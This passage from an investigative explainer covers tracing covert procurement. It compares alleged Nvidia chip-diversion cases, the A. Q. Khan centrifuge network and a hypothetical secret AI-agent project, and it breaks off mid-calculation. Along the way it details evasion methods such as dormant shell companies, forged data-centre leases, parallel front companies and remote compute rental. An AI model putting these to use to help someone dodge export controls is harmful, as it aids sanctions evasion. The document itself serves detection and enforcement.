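# Front companies and intermediaries in covert AI procurement: how hidden buyers are traced

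## What a hidden buyer needs and how intermediaries conceal it

Covert procurement means buying through other parties so that neither the seller nor the authorities learn who will use the goods. Governments have dealt with it for decades in the nuclear equipment trade, where the best-known example is the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Prosecutors have also alleged it in the AI hardware trade since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced computing chips. An investigator nearly always starts with the name on the order, which may well be that of a registered company with a bank account and a website, but still has to find out who will use the goods.

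### Hidden buyers and their lawful counterparts

The end user is the party that finally uses the goods, computing, data or labour. An intermediary is anyone between the seller and the end user, honest or not, such as a reseller, broker, freight forwarder, cloud reseller or recruiter.

A front company appears to trade for itself but acts for a hidden party. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reported a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that a supposed realty firm in Tampa was a front for shipping Nvidia's AI chips to China. A shell company is a legal entity with few or no staff, assets or operations. It may serve as a front, but many shells are ordinary holding companies that own shares or patents, and a front can have employees and real sales. A register extract and a visit to the address will usually show whether a company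 is a shell, but showing that it is a front takes evidence of who gives the instructions or supplies the money.

A pass-through buyer orders goods as if for its own use and then sends them to someone else. That false statement about use distinguishes it from a reseller, which says it will send the goods on but need not always say to whom. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), a guide for US exporters, describes a foreign distributor that refuses to name its customers "for competitive reasons" even when the American seller asks. The guide treats asking as due diligence and tells the exporter to report the distributor as the recipient, under the type "reseller/distributor". An unnamed end user is therefore normal in honest trade, and an investigator who treats every such gap as suspicious will flag many legitimate distributors.

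A company may also buy through an agent to keep its plans from competitors. This secrecy is lawful as long as nobody lies to a seller or an authority that is entitled to know who the buyer is.

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whoever the register names. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (Head Topics, 2026), a repost of an Associated Press story, describes a disputed example. By November 2023, Alice Huang's shares in Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had passed to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. But in May 2026, a short seller (an investor who gains when a share price falls) cited an employee as saying that she was still the boss. Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful, and Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime.

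Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, which is lawful in itself and routine in shipping. Diversion means sending them to a user or place other than the one declared. The two often go together because licensing depends on the destination. *Russia Due Diligence Guidance*, from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes front companies obtaining American goods through countries that had easier licensing than Russia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Trade data of this kind establish the route, but to call a shipment a diversion, an investigator also needs to know the destination declared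 to the seller.

### One order and the records it leaves

The generic chain has five parties. An end user that cannot buy openly tells a broker what it needs. The broker brings in a buyer of record, the company named on the purchase order. That company orders from a reseller, often a server maker or distributor, and the reseller buys from the manufacturer. The goods travel back down the chain, sometimes skipping the broker. Real chains vary in length, and one company can fill two roles.

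| Party | What it knows | What it may truthfully deny | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The real purpose; perhaps nobody in the chain except the broker | Having ordered anything from the seller | Power contract, data-centre lease, payments to the broker, serial numbers on the installed machines |
| Broker | The end user and the buyer of record | Having owned or shipped the goods | Messages, commission payments |
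| Buyer of record | Who pays it and where the goods go next | Knowing what the chips will compute, or who stands behind the broker | Company-register entry, purchase order, end-use statement, bank payment, import entry |
| Reseller | The buyer's name, address and statements | Knowing of any customer behind the buyer | Invoice, export declaration, shipping papers |
| Manufacturer | The reseller, and which units it sent there | Having dealt with the buyer of record at all | Serial numbers, shipping records, later service requests |

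Most of the denials in such a chain can be true, because one false claim by the buyer about where the goods will be used and by whom is enough to let everyone further up the chain deal in good faith. An interview with the reseller therefore often yields little, and the broker's messages are valuable when an investigator can get them. Prosecutors in a March 2026 case rely on group chats in which, they allege, three men discussed Chinese demand while their paperwork named buyers in Thailand; one seller's compliance controls had stopped a $170 million order, according to Gerut.

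In BIS's definitions for US licence applications, the purchaser is the person abroad who contracts to buy the goods. An intermediate consignee takes possession of them as an agent in order to deliver them. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the end-user receives and ultimately uses them. The distinction between the last three roles can matter a great deal to an investigator, because a forwarding agent may be an intermediate consignee but never the ultimate consignee or the end-user.

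A licence application has room for all four, but the ordinary export declaration does not. According to Shipping Solutions, a software vendor relaying US customs, the electronic filing has no entry for a purchaser or an end user. If the exporter knows only which country a distributor's customers are in, the Census Bureau has it file that country next to the distributor's name. A false destination can therefore make a licence seem unnecessary, which removes the one document that would have required the end user's name.

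Investigators have to link the remaining records to one another. An invoice ties the reseller to the buyer of record. Payment records can help show who funded that buyer, for instance if money arrived in its account from elsewhere the day before it paid. Customs entries connect a consignment to a port and a date, but they depend on what the declarant chose to write. Serial numbers are better evidence because they connect one machine to one sale, but someone has to see the machine or obtain a service record. The power contract shows who pays to run equipment at a given site, but not what the equipment is. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to find 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that the documents named, so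 the method misses any purchase with a vaguer description.

### What a covert agent project has to obtain

A covert agent project is a secret effort to build an autonomous general AI agent where a rule or agreement would forbid it. Such an agent carries out long and varied tasks with little supervision. The project needs computing, training data and environments, and people, which all leave very different traces.

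Chips that the project owns are the most visible purchase. They arrive as freight, need a building, and draw power and shed heat for as long as they run. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to get a written statement that the receiving data centre has the infrastructure to run the servers, and says that sites of 10 megawatts or more merit additional scrutiny. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server of its H100 generation at about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power somewhat under 8,000 such chips before allowing for cooling. A cluster of several hundred would draw around one megawatt, which is much easier to overlook among a city's industrial customers.

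Rented computing also leaves a physical trace, but it leads to the data centre that bought the chips, not to the tenant, who only gets a login. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Because nothing is shipped to the tenant, there is no customs entry for them, and the only records are an account, its payments and whatever usage logs the provider keeps. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them elsewhere. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade this, and a US rule of November 2026 addresses such renting directly.

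Data and training environments are files and software, so neither has to pass through a port. A training environment is a practice version of a web shop, an office or a code repository, in which an agent attempts tasks and a program scores the result. Evidence of these purchases has to come from contracts, invoices, payments and the suppliers' staff. Recruits are harder to hide completely because they have employment contracts, former colleagues and sometimes visas and an office, and they can talk. But a payroll entry shows that an engineer has an employer and reveals much less about what the engineer builds.

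### Two units for computing capacity

Investigators need a way to compare an order for one kind of chip with an order for another. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, counted in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

TPP ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

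Halving the bit length to 8 roughly doubles the number of operations the chip performs, so the product of the two stays about the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's legal rating by quoting its speed at another precision. The "aggregate TPP" of several chips is the sum of their individual values, according to the regulation text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Shipping papers list the most advanced chips under the control-list number 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that entry's control paragraphs with simpler ones in October 2023.

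An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing capacity expressed as the number of H100 chips that would supply it. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so a chip rated at 32,000 counts as two. The threshold in the November 2026 rule, 12 million aggregate TPP, comes to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing 12 million by 16,000 gives the same number. The H200 counts the same as the H100 even though it has much more memory, which matters for running large models, because TPP doesn't count memory or the links between chips. An estimate in H100-equivalents is therefore a good measure of the scale of a purchase but a poor guide to what the buyer could do with it.

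### What US export control asks of a seller

The first duty concerns the licence, the government's permission for a particular export. Before November 2026, an exporter of advanced AI chips needed one for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also needed one anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in group D:5, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. A sale to a buyer in a country that otherwise required no licence therefore still needed one if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The buyer's address would not reveal this, so the seller had to check who owned the buyer.

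Sellers rarely know such things for certain, but the law does not excuse them for that. The export rules define "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and an authority may infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. This wording has been in the rules since 1996, according to NYU's compliance blog, and enforcement has recently caught up with it. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty and settled over exports to China for a total of $140 million. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) interprets the BIS part of that settlement as based on what the company had reason to know.

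Between ignorance and knowledge stand the red flags, facts about a customer or order that oblige a careful seller to ask more before going on. BIS's know-your-customer guidance (a know-your-customer check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the purchase) works in steps:

1. The seller looks for abnormal circumstances in the information that reaches it. If it finds none, it may rely on what the customer says, with no general duty to "go behind" it.
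2. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire about the end use, the end user and the destination.
3. It then weighs everything again. If the explanation holds, the sale may go ahead.
4. If concern remains, the seller refrains or puts the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application.

The guidance also forbids self-blinding, such as having sales staff tell customers not to mention the real destination. It warns that one employee's knowledge can count against the whole firm.

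The control is weakest at the first step. A seller has no duty to ask further questions about an ordinary order from a plausible company, so the control is only as good as its list of red flags. BIS's May 2025 chip guidance added to that list for AI hardware. It names customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, large orders to a residential address, companies with hardly any online presence, and data centres that cannot confirm that they have the power or cooling. Honest start-ups will match several of these. A red flag creates a duty to ask, so an investigator who finds one in a seller's file knows that somebody should have asked questions, but it does not prove that the buyer was a front.

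The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Listing is an administrative decision and doesn't require a conviction. According to the 2025 guidance, BIS may list foreign parties that have broken no export rule. The list works by name, and some companies have got round it by forming affiliates that trade under other names, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. A rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. For now, a seller who finds no match in a name search learns little about the buyer's owners. The separate headquarters test for advanced chips fills part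 of this gap when the parent is Chinese, provided that the seller finds the parent.

### From export cases to a ban on agents

The known AI cases all concern export controls. For example, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is charged with routing servers to China through a sham company, and has pleaded not guilty. The charges would be the same whatever the servers were used to compute. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) likewise regulates chips and computing according to who gets access to them. No general ban on autonomous AI agents is in force, so nobody has had to trace purchases for a project that broke one. It is therefore an inference that the export cases can help prepare for such a ban.

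A hidden AI project would probably buy through the same kind of chain as an export-control evader, since it would face the same sellers and need somebody to sign the order. The warning signs are less likely to carry over, because export controls depend on where the goods are going and who owns the recipient. Under a ban on agents, a drug company and a forbidden project might lawfully order the same servers in the same town, and the offence would be in how they were used. A project in the manufacturer's own country would produce no customs entry, and a search for a Chinese parent company would find nothing. The investigator could still compare the buyer's stated purpose for the machines with the power bill, the data orders and the people on the payroll.

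## What nuclear procurement networks show

The network that supplied Libya's nuclear weapons programme until 2003 left one of the fullest public records of any hidden purchasing network. A. Q. Khan built it in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how he later used it to sell nuclear technology for profit. The goods were mostly parts for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that bombs need. Police, inspectors and courts then spent about a decade working out who had bought what from whom.

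### The order from Libya

Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry for it. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a summary report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, describes the later dealings. The two sides reached an agreement between 1989 and 1991, but a UN embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Contact resumed in 1995. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and two of a more advanced model in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 of the advanced model and later raised the order to 10,000.

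Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the A. Q. Khan network. Each centrifuge has about 100 different parts, so *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) puts the order at roughly a million components. The IAEA traced the manufacturing and shipping to companies and other entities in 13 countries.

Khan negotiated with the Libyans and supplied the designs. The broker was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family firm dealt in computers. He had met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Much of that report rests on Tahir's own statements, and he had an interest in spreading the blame. The evidence for his payments is stronger. Albright and Rietz, who watched the proceedings, report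 in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (2012) that Swiss judges presented evidence that one family of suppliers had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir.

That family was the Tinners, headed by Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had known Khan since the 1970s and brought in his sons Marco and Urs. All three pleaded guilty in 2012 to knowingly aiding Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s to June 2003. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, to five and a half years for arranging the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and takes it out. Tahir also named a British engineer, Peter Griffin, as the planner of a machine shop in Libya. Griffin's son denied that either of them had broken the law, and no prosecutor brought a case against them.

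The trading companies in Dubai received the goods. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian subsidiary of the oil-services group Scomi, sent four shipments to Aryash Trading Company between December 2002 and August 2003. A delivery note dated 1 August 2002 names Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai as the recipient, but SCOPE sent the goods to another firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, because Urs Tinner, the factory's technical consultant, told it to. When a consultant redirects a shipment after the paperwork has been written, investigators have good reason to ask whom he works for.

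Tahir told the police that Khan's network was loose and had no rigid hierarchy. This might sound self-serving, but others reached the same view. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, summarised *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier he had edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with Khan, some of which started deals without him.

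### What the workshops were told

SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and machined parts for cars and the petroleum industry. Tahir offered it an order worth about 13 million ringgit that looked like its usual work, making oil and gas components for shipment to Dubai. Urs Tinner came as a consultant to show the staff how to make them. He took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disc and his own personnel file.

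The staff told police that none of this had made them suspicious. They plausibly didn't know. When the police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear regulators, the regulators could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. They said that the parts might fit "many industrial or home components" and that identifying them would require seeing much more of the assembly. A company representative told the Taipei Times (2004) that SCOPE's engineers lacked the expertise to know what the items were for. Che Lokman, who also answered questions about the factory, said that up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made the parts.

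The police concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled SCOPE and that it had broken no law. That finding was convenient for the government since, according to Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*, the company was linked to the prime minister's son. Albright and Hinderstein, who had no such interest, also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware.

The police account of the raw material, however, is at best incomplete. It describes 300 tonnes of two common grades of aluminium, bought from Bikar Metal in Singapore, and says that neither grade was under export control. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group that Albright heads, obtained hundreds of the supplier's documents in 2004. Its published sample, *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), includes a June 2002 invoice to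 Urs Tinner at SCOPE for tubes of a third, stronger grade. These were blanks for the rotor, the part that spins, and they appear on international control lists. The paperwork therefore did contain a warning sign, but it doesn't show that SCOPE's managers understood it, because Tinner handled the buying and, according to ISIS, a different company nearby machined the rotor tubes.

Another of the network's suppliers, Johan Meyer of Tradefin Engineering in South Africa, admitted to prosecutors in 2004 that he knew his equipment was for a uranium-enrichment plant. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets, but it is less clear what their owners were told. The Malaysian police say only that some of the network's suppliers probably guessed the purpose, while others believed the parts were oil-drilling or water-treatment equipment.

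In an earlier Libyan purchase, engineers at a private company drew up detailed designs in 1986 for four nuclear facilities, including a plant to separate plutonium. Two decades later, they told the IAEA that they had known the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Workers like these can't name the end user, but they may be able to tell investigators about requirements that few other customers would have.

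### The seizure of the BBC China

In autumn 2003, a freighter called the *BBC China* carried the last SCOPE parts from Dubai towards Libya. According to a report reproduced by OODA Loop (2004), American officials told the press that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and that satellites had followed the cargo to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery". German and Italian authorities helped divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers on 4 October.

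The Malaysian police list nine kinds of component from those containers, 25,442 pieces in total, packed in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. If each centrifuge takes one outer casing, the 2,208 casings were enough for little more than a fifth of the 10,000 machines on order. None of the pieces was a rotor, and Libya never received any rotating parts for the advanced model. These are the hardest parts to make, and Tradefin had tried and failed to produce the rotors in South Africa.

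The interception also missed centrifuge parts from Turkey, which stayed on board the same ship and reached Libya. Tahir claimed that two weeks later he sent on a further Turkish consignment, of electrical equipment, also without trouble. The Malaysian police thought this odd and suggested treating the whole operation with scepticism. Albright and Hinderstein give the simpler explanation that the agencies' intelligence was incomplete. If they are right, the agencies had better sources on the Malaysian workshop than on the Turkish suppliers, and even a successful seizure reveals little about the same buyer's other suppliers.

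Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003 and handed over what it had, including the Turkish parts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon. He later said he had only followed government orders, which Albright and Rietz consider hardly credible.

### Informants and invoices

Intelligence services found the network years before the seizure. By April 2000 British analysts had evidence that somebody was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and that Khan was involved. By 2003 they had names of individual suppliers, banks and shipping companies. They held off to learn how far the network reached. Albright and Hinderstein are much more critical of the 1980s and 1990s, when in their view the United States and its allies had plenty of hints, including evidence of Pakistani help to Iran, but put other priorities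 first. The two accounts cover different periods, so both can be true. The wait after 2000 also did harm, since parts for the advanced model began to arrive in Libya in large quantities in December 2002.

Accounts differ on how much the Tinners helped the agencies. Urs Tinner said in a Swiss documentary that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment, Dawn reported. Some press accounts date his work for the CIA from 2000 or 2001. His father told the court that he had made the first contact himself. The family's contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company that agreed to pay a million dollars, is dated 18 June 2003. But according to a Swiss parliamentary report cited by Swissinfo, six CIA agents approached Marco Tinner and won his cooperation on 21 June 2003, three days after the contract's date.

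The supplier's papers give a little evidence about when Urs Tinner began helping the CIA. In March 2002 he had SCOPE complain to Bikar about the quality of its aluminium tubes, about a fifth of which were poor. He would have had little reason to complain if he was already sabotaging the parts, so ISIS doubts that he was helping the CIA that early. ISIS's *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* calls the family's role important but often exaggerated, frequently with the family's encouragement. The Swiss judges gave the Tinners little credit for their help because the Tinners would not describe or prove it in detail.

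The evidence needed for a fuller answer may no longer exist. The Swiss government ordered the seized evidence destroyed in November 2007 and had earlier refused to let prosecutors pursue the political offences. As a result, the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland could not satisfactorily establish whether the accused had helped foreign services, according to its *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). Copies of some files survived elsewhere, partly because Switzerland had shared them with other governments and the IAEA.

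As far as the public evidence shows, trade records contributed almost nothing to the discovery. Bikar's invoices from 2001 and 2002, exchanged by ordinary fax, named Tinner and gave the dimensions of each tube. But nobody who might have recognised the dimensions saw the invoices before 2004. The Malaysian regulators likewise said that recognising the parts required first knowing that a secret network was supplying Libya.

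After the exposure, the IAEA compared the same payment and shipping records with interviews and with the equipment in Libya, and on that basis accepted Libya's account of the 10,000-machine order. Japanese media reported that inspectors had found a precision measuring instrument made by Mitutoyo at a Libyan research site, and that SCOPE had bought it in late 2001. The instrument was easier to trace to its buyer than a piece of machined aluminium because it was a catalogue product and the manufacturer had sales records for it.

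Libya cooperated, but its first account was incomplete and dated its purchases from Khan to 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya disclosed the 1984 meeting and the 1991 agreement only after members of the network contradicted that account to the IAEA in 2007. Albright and Hinderstein also report a suspicion that early news of the ship's seizure warned others in the network, some of whom destroyed evidence.

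### Iran's fronts and what followed their listing

Iran was Khan's customer before Libya was. Albright and Hinderstein date the first help to 1987 and count 500 centrifuges of the older type among the deliveries of the mid-1990s. Tahir said he shipped two containers of used machines from Dubai to Iran in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Such a payment would leave no bank record, so the only evidence for it is Tahir's word.

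Fitzpatrick reports that Iran, like Pakistan and Iraq, often sent two or three agents or front companies after the same product so that at least one would succeed. Each seller sees only one plausible enquiry, but a manufacturer that compares enquiries across all its distributors may notice that several apparently unconnected firms want the same unusual specification. Fitzpatrick also mentions procurement agents who paid up to 50 per cent above the market price, a red flag that a seller can see alone.

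Kalaye Electric in Tehran passed for a watchmaker, but it was a cover for the nuclear work itself. By Iran's account, it housed most of the country's centrifuge research from 1997 to 2002. An Iranian exile group named it in August 2002, along with the enrichment site at Natanz. When inspectors asked about it in 2003, Iran first said that the workshop had only made components and that no nuclear material had been there. Iran did not allow sampling until August, after it had altered the premises considerably. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

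The UN Security Council put Kalaye on its sanctions list in December 2006. By then Iran had moved the research to Natanz, so the listing could do little to interrupt it. The measures lapsed under the later nuclear agreement, and Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China reject that step as invalid.

The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals dealer also known as Karl Lee, shows more directly what can happen after a front is sanctioned. The US Treasury sanctioned his company, LIMMT, in June 2006 for supplying Iran's missile programme, and sanctioned Li himself in April 2009. That month the Manhattan District Attorney charged him with using false company names to move payments through New York banks. A federal indictment unsealed in April 2014 alleged that he had kept trading through a string of front companies, making more than 165 dollar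 transactions worth about $8.5 million since the 2006 sanctions. The Treasury sanctioned eight more companies the same day. These remain allegations. Li told Reuters in 2013 that LIMMT had stopped selling to Iran after the American sanctions, and he was beyond the reach of US courts when the indictment was unsealed.

If the indictment is right, listing LIMMT made Li give up a company name and perhaps caused him some trouble with banks. The listing dates don't show how quickly he replaced it, because a company that the Treasury listed in 2014 may have been trading for him for several years or for a few months. An investigator could find out from the dates of the company's incorporation, first shipment and first payment. A cautious seller should therefore look at new customers that appear soon after a listing and want the same goods as the listed firm, particularly if they share its address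 or staff.

Khan's network could also replace some of its suppliers. Tahir reportedly planned in 2001 to make components in Turkey, then moved the work to Malaysia. When he found Griffin unsuitable as a consultant there, he brought in Urs Tinner. If SCOPE had refused the order, another of the 30 capable Malaysian firms might have accepted it. But no workshop the network tried could produce the advanced rotors. Losing one supplier of ordinary parts would have delayed the network by some months, whereas the plant could not have worked without the rotors. Albright and Hinderstein still thought Libya could have finished the plant in four or five years with continued help.

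### How long the networks ran

| Operation | Start | Exposure | What exposed it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's sales to Iran | 1987 | 2002–2003 | Exile group's disclosure, then inspections | Collapse of the supply network in 2003–2004 |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Agreement by 1991; first centrifuges in 1997 | October 2003 | Intelligence services and their informants | Seizure of the ship, Libya's renunciation, arrests |
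| Kalaye Electric | 1997, by Iran's account | 2002–2003 | Exile group, then laboratory samples | Iran moved the work to Natanz |
| Li Fangwei's sales to Iran (alleged) | Before June 2006 | June 2006, again in 2009 and 2014 | US investigations, including of bank payments | No end shown in the 2014 charges |

Khan's sales to Iran continued for about 15 years before the public learned of them, although intelligence services had suspected Pakistani aid since the early 1990s. The deliveries to Libya lasted six years. Nothing in the public record shows that a seller's routine check exposed any of the first three cases. Li's case differs because dollar payments pass through American banks, so prosecutors had records of transactions between foreign companies that had never shipped anything from the United States.

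The punishments were mild. Urs and Marco Tinner received prison sentences of 50 and 41 months, according to The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012), and had already served them in custody. (Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, but his detention from September 2005 to January 2009 fits 41 months better.) Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charging him. No prosecutor charged the directors of SCOPE or the head of Bikar's Singapore branch. Fitzpatrick warned in 2007 that some of Khan's associates seemed to have escaped attention and might resume business after lying low, since a network without a hierarchy can outlive its leader.

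### How chips differ from centrifuge parts

A hidden AI project would probably buy through a similar chain, but the goods are very different, which changes what an investigator could find.

Centrifuge parts were made to order from drawings, and almost nobody outside the trade could identify them. Once the IAEA had identified them, it could largely infer their purpose. Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are standard goods from a few designers. The servers in the Supermicro case, for instance, were ordinary products. A customs officer can read an accelerator's model number off the box but can't tell what it will be used for. An AI investigator's main difficulty will therefore be establishing the use of the goods, whereas nuclear investigators struggled mainly to recognise them.

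Standard goods also simplify the buyer's work. Each machine in Libya's order needed about 100 kinds of part, spread over 13 countries, and Albright and Rietz estimate that 50 or more key people took part. Any of them might have talked, and the CIA needed only a few to do so. Someone buying complete servers may need one broker, one company to sign and one reseller, so fewer people know about the purchase and informants should be rarer. But when a supplier refuses, an AI project can't turn to one of 30 small machine shops. Although it can find another reseller, the chips still come from the same few designers, whose sales records cover nearly every unit.

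Serial numbers make those records much more useful. Investigators could tie SCOPE's casings to the company mainly because the boxes still had its logo on them. The closest nuclear precedent is the Mitutoyo instrument in Libya, whose sales record became useful only after inspectors had found the instrument.

Electricity use may help to find the servers. Parts for Libya sat in Dubai for years without using any power, and Libya moved its unfinished centrifuges to another site in 2002 for security reasons. Chips in a warehouse also use no power, but they compute nothing there and lose value as better ones come out. A buyer therefore has good reason to switch them on soon, and a large installation then needs a power contract.

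Investigators have less time to stop covert AI procurement than they had with nuclear procurement. Three years after placing its large order, Libya had not received one complete machine from it, so British and American agencies could keep watching for much of that time. Servers arrive assembled, and a project with a prepared site could probably use them within weeks of delivery. An agency that waits to map the whole network might therefore act only after the computing it hoped to prevent is done. This is an inference from the nature of the goods, and no public case has tested it.

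A covert AI project can rent computing power remotely and download the results, which has hardly any counterpart in nuclear procurement. Libya could not have obtained enriched uranium this way, because uranium has to be physically shipped. Renting leaves no shipment to seize, so a rented project resembles the Khan network's drawings more than its hardware. The IAEA noted with concern that much of Khan's sensitive material, including information on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Governments seized the containers at Taranto and shipped Libya's equipment to the United States, but they could never be sure they had every copy of the files, and the same would be true of a trained model.

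The law may also not yet cover the trade. The Malaysian police found that no national law covered the seized parts, so a regulator who inspected every box would still have found no offence by SCOPE. A seller today is in a similar position unless the order breaks an export rule, because no general ban on agents is in force. Verification proposals for AI aim to pair such a ban with inspectors. The nuclear inspectors had a treaty and access to the sites, but they still needed informants to tell them which country to look at.

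## Trace a chip order to the place where the chips run

An order for AI servers leaves records that an investigator can follow from the seller towards the machines. Between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced at least five cases in which they allege that Nvidia chips went to China without a licence. At least two men and one company have pleaded guilty, and at least three other defendants have pleaded not guilty. An agent seeking an arrest warrant has to tell a judge the basis for the suspicion, so the court papers explain in some detail what investigators learned from which records and witnesses.

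An investigator can ask five questions about a chip order. It makes sense to start with those that documents alone can answer, because the last requires a site visit.

1. Does the buyer have a real business? (Company register, accounts, the address.)
2. Can its site house and power the machines? (Lease, power contract.)
3. Who pays? (Bank records.)
4. Does the route make sense? (Export filings, packing lists, import entries.)
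5. Do the serial numbers turn up where the buyer declared? (The manufacturer's sales records, compared with the machines themselves.)

### Does the buyer have a real business?

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global, of Sugar Land near Houston, in November 2014, but the company did no business before October 2024 and its address was a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, which draws on the court papers. Its first deal was worth $10.8 million. It would still have passed a quick check of the company register, because it was almost ten years old when it began to order Nvidia chips. A seller who checks how old a corporate customer is should therefore also ask for accounts or the names of earlier suppliers, which a dormant company can't honestly provide.

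Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, the supposed real estate firm in Tampa, never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An order for data-centre chips from an estate agent ought to prompt questions even if the firm does sell property.

Some companies in these chains showed few signs of real business. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox describes a Colorado company listed as the exporter on shipments to Canada. Agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company, and they could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity. After agents detained a related consignment, people connected with it discussed using another Colorado company in their explanation. One of them circulated a note describing that second company as a shell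 that could not withstand close scrutiny and suggesting a simple website as cover. A website is therefore weak evidence of a real business unless it is older than the order. An investigator can check its age from the domain's registration date and archived copies.

A working business may also sell to a false customer. Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, traded under its own name. The allegations against its owner, Greg Lui, concern the customers he named in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The investigator has to check every company between the seller and the declared end user, not only the one that signed the order.

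### Can its site house and power the order?

Supermicro, a Californian server maker, sold a very large number of machines to a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call only Company-1. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 was a pass-through buyer for customers in China. As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments and began audits. Some of the defendants then allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment.

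A lease that comes from the buyer needs confirming with the landlord. The electricity supplier can then say what connection the building has, and the order itself tells the investigator what size to look for. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. If each held eight chips and drew about 10 kilowatts, running them all would take

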